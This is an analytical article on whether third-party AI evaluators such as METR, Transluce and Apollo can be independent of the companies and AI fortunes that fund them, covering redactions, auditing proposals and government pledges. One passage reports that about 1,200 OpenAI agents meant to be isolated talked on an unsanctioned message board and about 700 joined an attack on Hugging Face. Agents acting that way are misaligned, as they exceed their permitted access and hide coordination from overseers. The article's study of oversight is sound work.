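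The letter would allow companies to redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. It also says evaluators should be able to speak directly to a company's board and have the same level of access as highly privileged employees. Its last condition is protection from retaliation, including funding that evaluators can count on even if their conclusions are unflattering.

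Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 people had signed, including the head of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel. Several other signatories run organisations that could be hired under these rules, such as Transluce and FAR.AI, so they have a financial interest in requiring companies to employ several evaluators, although that does not make the conditions unreasonable.

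In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. Anthropic's criteria for independence are that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A ban on shares is easy to apply, but operational dependence is harder to avoid because an embedded evaluator needs the company's permission to see almost anything. When the evaluator is a large consulting firm, Anthropic should also publish any other business it does with the firm, since a firm that did much other business with Anthropic would not meet the criteria.

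### What Anthropic redacted

The first large test of these terms came on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A large speedup would be worrying because AI systems could help build their successors faster than people could make them safe.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

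That reason fits the letter's exception for intellectual property, but a right to redact anything non-public is broader than the letter would allow. The public mostly cannot check the verdict. Earlier in the year, four companies had accepted similar terms for METR's report on whether AI agents might cause harm inside those companies. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but, according to METR, had no editorial control.

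The arrangement still gave outsiders information they could not have got from Anthropic's public report. In August, Anthropic had stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the same report, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

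In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify or disprove. Cotra concludes that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment.

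This also makes conflicts of interest more important. A financial auditor with a friend at the company still has to follow accounting rules, and another auditor can repeat the calculations. But two honest evaluators can read the same internal evidence about AI risk and reach different conclusions, so a slight sympathy for the company could change the result without anyone noticing.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Companies would find it harder to hide a failed claim through redactions, because the public would know what they had claimed. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, so it should disclose whether any company it evaluates is a customer.

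### The objection about AI fortunes

Bak-Coleman argues more broadly that evaluators who take no payments from a company can still depend on the wealth it creates. In this account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the charitable fund Longview Philanthropy and now heads the evaluation group Guidelight. Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. The forum's letter also lists Dattani as a co-founder of a company that insures AI risks.

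These career paths show that the field is small and closely connected, but they are weaker evidence that anyone has softened a finding. Transluce's funding figures are more useful to the critics because they measure financial dependence directly and come from the organisation itself.

The problem also affects evaluators that take no money from AI employees. Stan reported that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the two organisations OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

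Berger's figure was a projection for all American philanthropy, and only part of that money would go to AI safety. Half of the condition has since been met, as Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026).

An evaluator whose donors hold AI shares could lose funding even if no sponsor threatened to cancel a grant. If it published a report so alarming that investors sold AI shares, many of its donors would become poorer and might give less, even if they all admired the report. Having many donors would not help, because they would lose money at the same time.

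An ordinary fall in share prices would probably have a modest effect on a single evaluator. If AI employees provide 38% of Transluce's revenue and their giving falls in line with share prices, a 30% drop would cut its income by about 11%. That would hurt, but a sensible reserve could cover the loss for a while. An organisation that got nearly all its money from AI fortunes would lose close to 30%.

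Donors can also influence which risks get attention, without changing any result. People who made their money in AI and worry about losing control of AI systems will tend to fund evaluators who share that worry. They may be less interested in evaluators who study job losses or the power of AI companies. This would be industrial selection with donors in place of sponsors, and nobody has measured how strong the effect is. Transluce's work on mental health shows that these donors' money also supports research on subjects other than catastrophes.

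### The evaluators' answers and their record

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charities, and that former AI employees have sold theirs. Selling removes the direct financial stake. An owner who moves shares to a charity can no longer personally spend the money, but the charity will still have less to give away if the price falls.

Bak-Coleman also asks how people would feel if oil investors' charities funded the groups that inspect oil companies. Most would probably be suspicious, and public trust matters for an inspector. But the comparison omits the donors' motives. An Anthropic employee who donates to Transluce is paying for scrutiny of Anthropic, among others, and many such donors may fear a disaster more than a lower share price. Philip Morris International had no comparable reason to want its foundation to criticize it.

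Few people outside AI companies have worked with the most advanced models before release, so excluding everyone with ties to the industry would also exclude much of that experience. A team without it might be formally more independent, but a company could mislead it more easily. A temporary restriction, such as a year's wait before assessing a former employer, would lose less expertise than a permanent ban.

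METR has published several findings that AI companies would not have liked. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from AI that speeds up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about overall risk because of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

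Anthropic kept METR on after the criticism and gave it much deeper access five months later. This is fairly good evidence against the fear that companies won't invite critical evaluators back, at least for one company and this kind of criticism.

In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* described the Hugging Face break-in. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI still signed METR up for its embedded assessments in November.

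In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on the same day as the larger assessment, two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, when the company had unusually good reason to want a favorable report.

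None of these findings required a company to withdraw a product or stop training a model, so they are only a partial test of METR's independence. They also provide little evidence of how AI fortunes affect an evaluator's donations, because METR refuses money from frontier companies' employees. A seriously damaging report on Anthropic by Transluce would be a better test, especially if Transluce's next figures showed that Anthropic's staff had kept donating.

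### Rules for professional auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that specialist auditors check AI companies' safety claims much as accountants check their finances. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait a set period, a rule that would have covered both Cunningham's move and the job talks at Anthropic. Standard contract terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

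The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out any important deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a completely independent auditor would therefore have to trust the company a good deal today.

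They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees company accountants. The new body could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Outsiders would then have the power to punish a biased auditor, which AEF-1 does not give them.

Staff from METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Epoch AI are among the paper's authors, although not all authors endorse every claim, according to the paper. These organisations would be obvious candidates for the new auditing work. Most of the rules would make that work harder for them, which counts in the proposal's favour, but they would benefit from the recommendation to expand the profession quickly.

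### Taking the choice away from the company

Most of these rules leave the company free to choose its evaluator, which matters even if every evaluator is honest. If three of ten qualified groups would judge a particular safety plan inadequate, a company that knows their reputations can avoid those three every time. If an outside body instead picked a group at random each year, the company would have a 30% chance of getting one of the three in any year, and about a 66% chance of getting at least one in three years.

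Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier AI companies pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first capital. Pooling would weaken the link between a particular company and its evaluator. But the forum belongs to the companies, so the sponsors could end up controlling the pool, as happened with the AI Safety Fund.

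A compulsory annual fee would go further. Each developer would pay a fixed sum whether or not it liked the last report, and an independent body would choose and pay the evaluator. The company could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a security problem or owning shares in a rival, but it could not choose the replacement. The evaluator would have no reason to please the company or a donor. A fee of $12 million from each of six companies would raise about as much as METR's donors committed in the six months to August.

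The small number of evaluators is the main obstacle. If only two groups can assess whether a model might escape human control, assigning them at random makes little difference, because the company will soon be evaluated by both. Whoever makes the assignments would also become a target for lobbying. A fee set as a percentage of AI companies' revenue would bring back part of the original problem, since evaluators as a group would earn more when those companies did well. A flat fee adjusted for inflation would avoid this.

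In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of AI evaluators, as Johnson reported. A public body could assign evaluators from that registry, although that would be a further step. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require AI companies to embed evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit.

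The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would have independent experts evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supported the bill because it would create a market in independent verification. Such a market would help train more evaluators, but it would also reward evaluators who are easy to work with if the companies are the customers and can choose freely.

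### The White House pledge and the industry's own standards body

The outside audits that AI companies have promised the US government are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before the standards for checking those controls are settled.

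OpenAI says its November agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, meet its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible and approved of the assessors. But the agreements fell short of the stronger promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees. Because a company can satisfy a loosely worded pledge with a much narrower arrangement than the public expects, each company should publish its contracts with auditors, including who pays, what the auditors can see and who can end the agreement.

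Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body of their own, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. It may be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The standards body's independence will depend mainly on who appoints its directors, who pays for it and whether a company can leave when it dislikes a standard. If the three founders control all of these, the body will be no more independent than the Frontier Model Forum. The founders could give up some control by committing several years of funding in advance and giving most of the board's votes to people who neither own shares in AI companies nor work for them. A company could gain more from influencing this body than from influencing any one evaluator, because gaps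 in the body's standards would carry over to every audit that used them.
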